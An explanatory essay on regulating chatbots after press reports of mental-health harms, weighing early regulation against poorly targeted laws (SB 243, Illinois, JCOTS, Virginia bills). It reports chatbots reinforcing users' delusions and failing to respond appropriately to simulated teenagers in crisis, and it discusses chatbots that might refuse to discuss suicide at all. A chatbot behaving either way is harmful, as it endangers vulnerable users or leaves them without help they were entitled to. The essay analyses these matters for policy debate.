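Regulators look for rare drug reactions in two stages. First, doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected reactions without having to prove that the drug caused them. The regulator then checks whether a reaction is reported unusually often with one drug, and researchers test the suspicion in studies with a comparison group. Supporters of early regulation can argue that journalists handled the first stage for chatbots by reporting suspected harms, because nobody else was doing so.

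The dates support them. Newspapers were describing delusional ChatGPT users by June 2025, five months before the Aarhus preprint. The companies had users' conversations all along, but OpenAI didn't publish its estimates of how many users showed signs of psychosis or suicidal planning until October 2025.

Researchers later confirmed the newspapers' warning about how chatbots could behave, though not necessarily the warning about their effect on users. The London test of eight chatbots used scripts that mirrored cases from the media, and *An Echo Chamber of One* reports that the chatbots offered a safety intervention in only about 40% of the turns that called for one.

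Acting on a newspaper story has a precedent. In November 1961 a German paediatrician, Widukind Lenz, suspected that the sedative thalidomide was causing birth defects. A Sunday newspaper reported his suspicion on 26 November, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug from the German market the next day. If it had waited for a large study, more children would have been harmed.

JCOTS makes a similar argument, using social media as its example. Researchers still disagree about whether social media harms teenagers' mental health in general. Meanwhile, companies made voluntary promises that often didn't work as intended. JCOTS quotes professors Amy Orben and J. Nathan Matias, who argue that companies have used the difficulty of reaching scientific answers "to delay accountability". Orben and her colleagues also told the British government that serious harm to individuals has been enough to force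 changes to other unsafe products.

### Rules built on extreme cases

Newspapers can also raise a false alarm. In 1998 a paper about 12 children led to years of stories linking the MMR vaccine to autism. The warning did more harm than the vaccine because it put parents off vaccinating their children. By 2004 only about 80% of English two-year-olds had had the vaccine, down from 92%. The journal eventually retracted the paper.

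Chatbot stories are more reliable than that, because many are based on transcripts. But critics also say extreme cases lead legislators to regulate the wrong products. The Setzer case involved a companion app, so SB 243 and many of the bills that followed are about companion chatbots. Yet 59% of American teenagers use ChatGPT and only 9% use Character.AI. In Britain, 5% of people who use AI for emotional support use products marketed for companionship.

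Companion apps do seem more dangerous per conversation. JCOTS describes a 2025 test with simulated teenagers in crisis, in which companion chatbots responded appropriately 22% of the time and general-purpose ones more than 80% of the time. If those averages apply to Character.AI and ChatGPT, and the same share of each product's teenage users has a crisis, ChatGPT would give up to 12 bad responses for every seven from Character.AI, and a law that covered only companion apps could miss more than half of those bad responses.

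The Illinois law restricts products that offer therapy, including purpose-built ones like Therabot, which have the best evidence of benefit, but it barely affects ChatGPT, which many people use for support even though it doesn't claim to be a therapist. JCOTS cites a 2026 study in which models trained for mental health handled crises significantly better than general-purpose ones.

Strict rules could also take away help that people value. In a press release from Senator Padilla, Garcia welcomed SB 243 as a law that would stop chatbots from discussing suicide with children and vulnerable people. The law requires a protocol and referrals to crisis services, but it doesn't require chatbots to avoid the subject. A company afraid of lawsuits might make its chatbot avoid it anyway, which is close to what Miers fears. On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader California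 bill, AB 1064, out of a similar worry that it might lead to a total ban on chatbots for minors.

Some of the rules may have no effect. SB 243 requires a reminder every three hours when minors are in continuing conversations. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the average Character.AI user spends around two hours a day on the app, so a typical user would stop before the first reminder was due. JCOTS proposes a reminder every two hours for all users, and Virginia's two bills would have required notices every 30 minutes. JCOTS admits that the available policy solutions are untested.

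### How each side answers the other

Supporters of early action can accept much of this criticism, because most of it is about poorly targeted laws. JCOTS recommends covering all chatbots, exempting those shown to be safe, and reviewing the law after one year. The exemption would protect a well-tested therapy product. A reminder that turns out to be useless does users very little harm, whereas a chatbot that encourages a suicidal teenager could lead to the teenager's death.

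Critics can reply that bad rules tend to stay in force, and that their victims are hard to see. If a chatbot refuses to talk to a suicidal person who then dies, there is no transcript of harmful advice and probably no lawsuit or news story. Chung and colleagues found calls for regulation in most of the articles they reviewed, so legislators who rely on the press will hear far less about the harm regulation could do than about the case for it.

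That is a good reason to be careful with bans, but a weaker argument against making companies share information. One of the Virginia bills would have required companies to report deaths, suicide attempts and psychiatric emergencies linked to a chatbot within 15 days, the same deadline American drug makers have for reporting serious unexpected reactions. These reports would also be biased, because people report a problem more often once it has been in the news. But researchers would no longer have to depend on families who go to a lawyer or a journalist.

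Starting in July 2027, California's SB 243 will require companies to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. They won't have to report how many users they have, so the first headlines based on those reports may again give a count without the total number of users.
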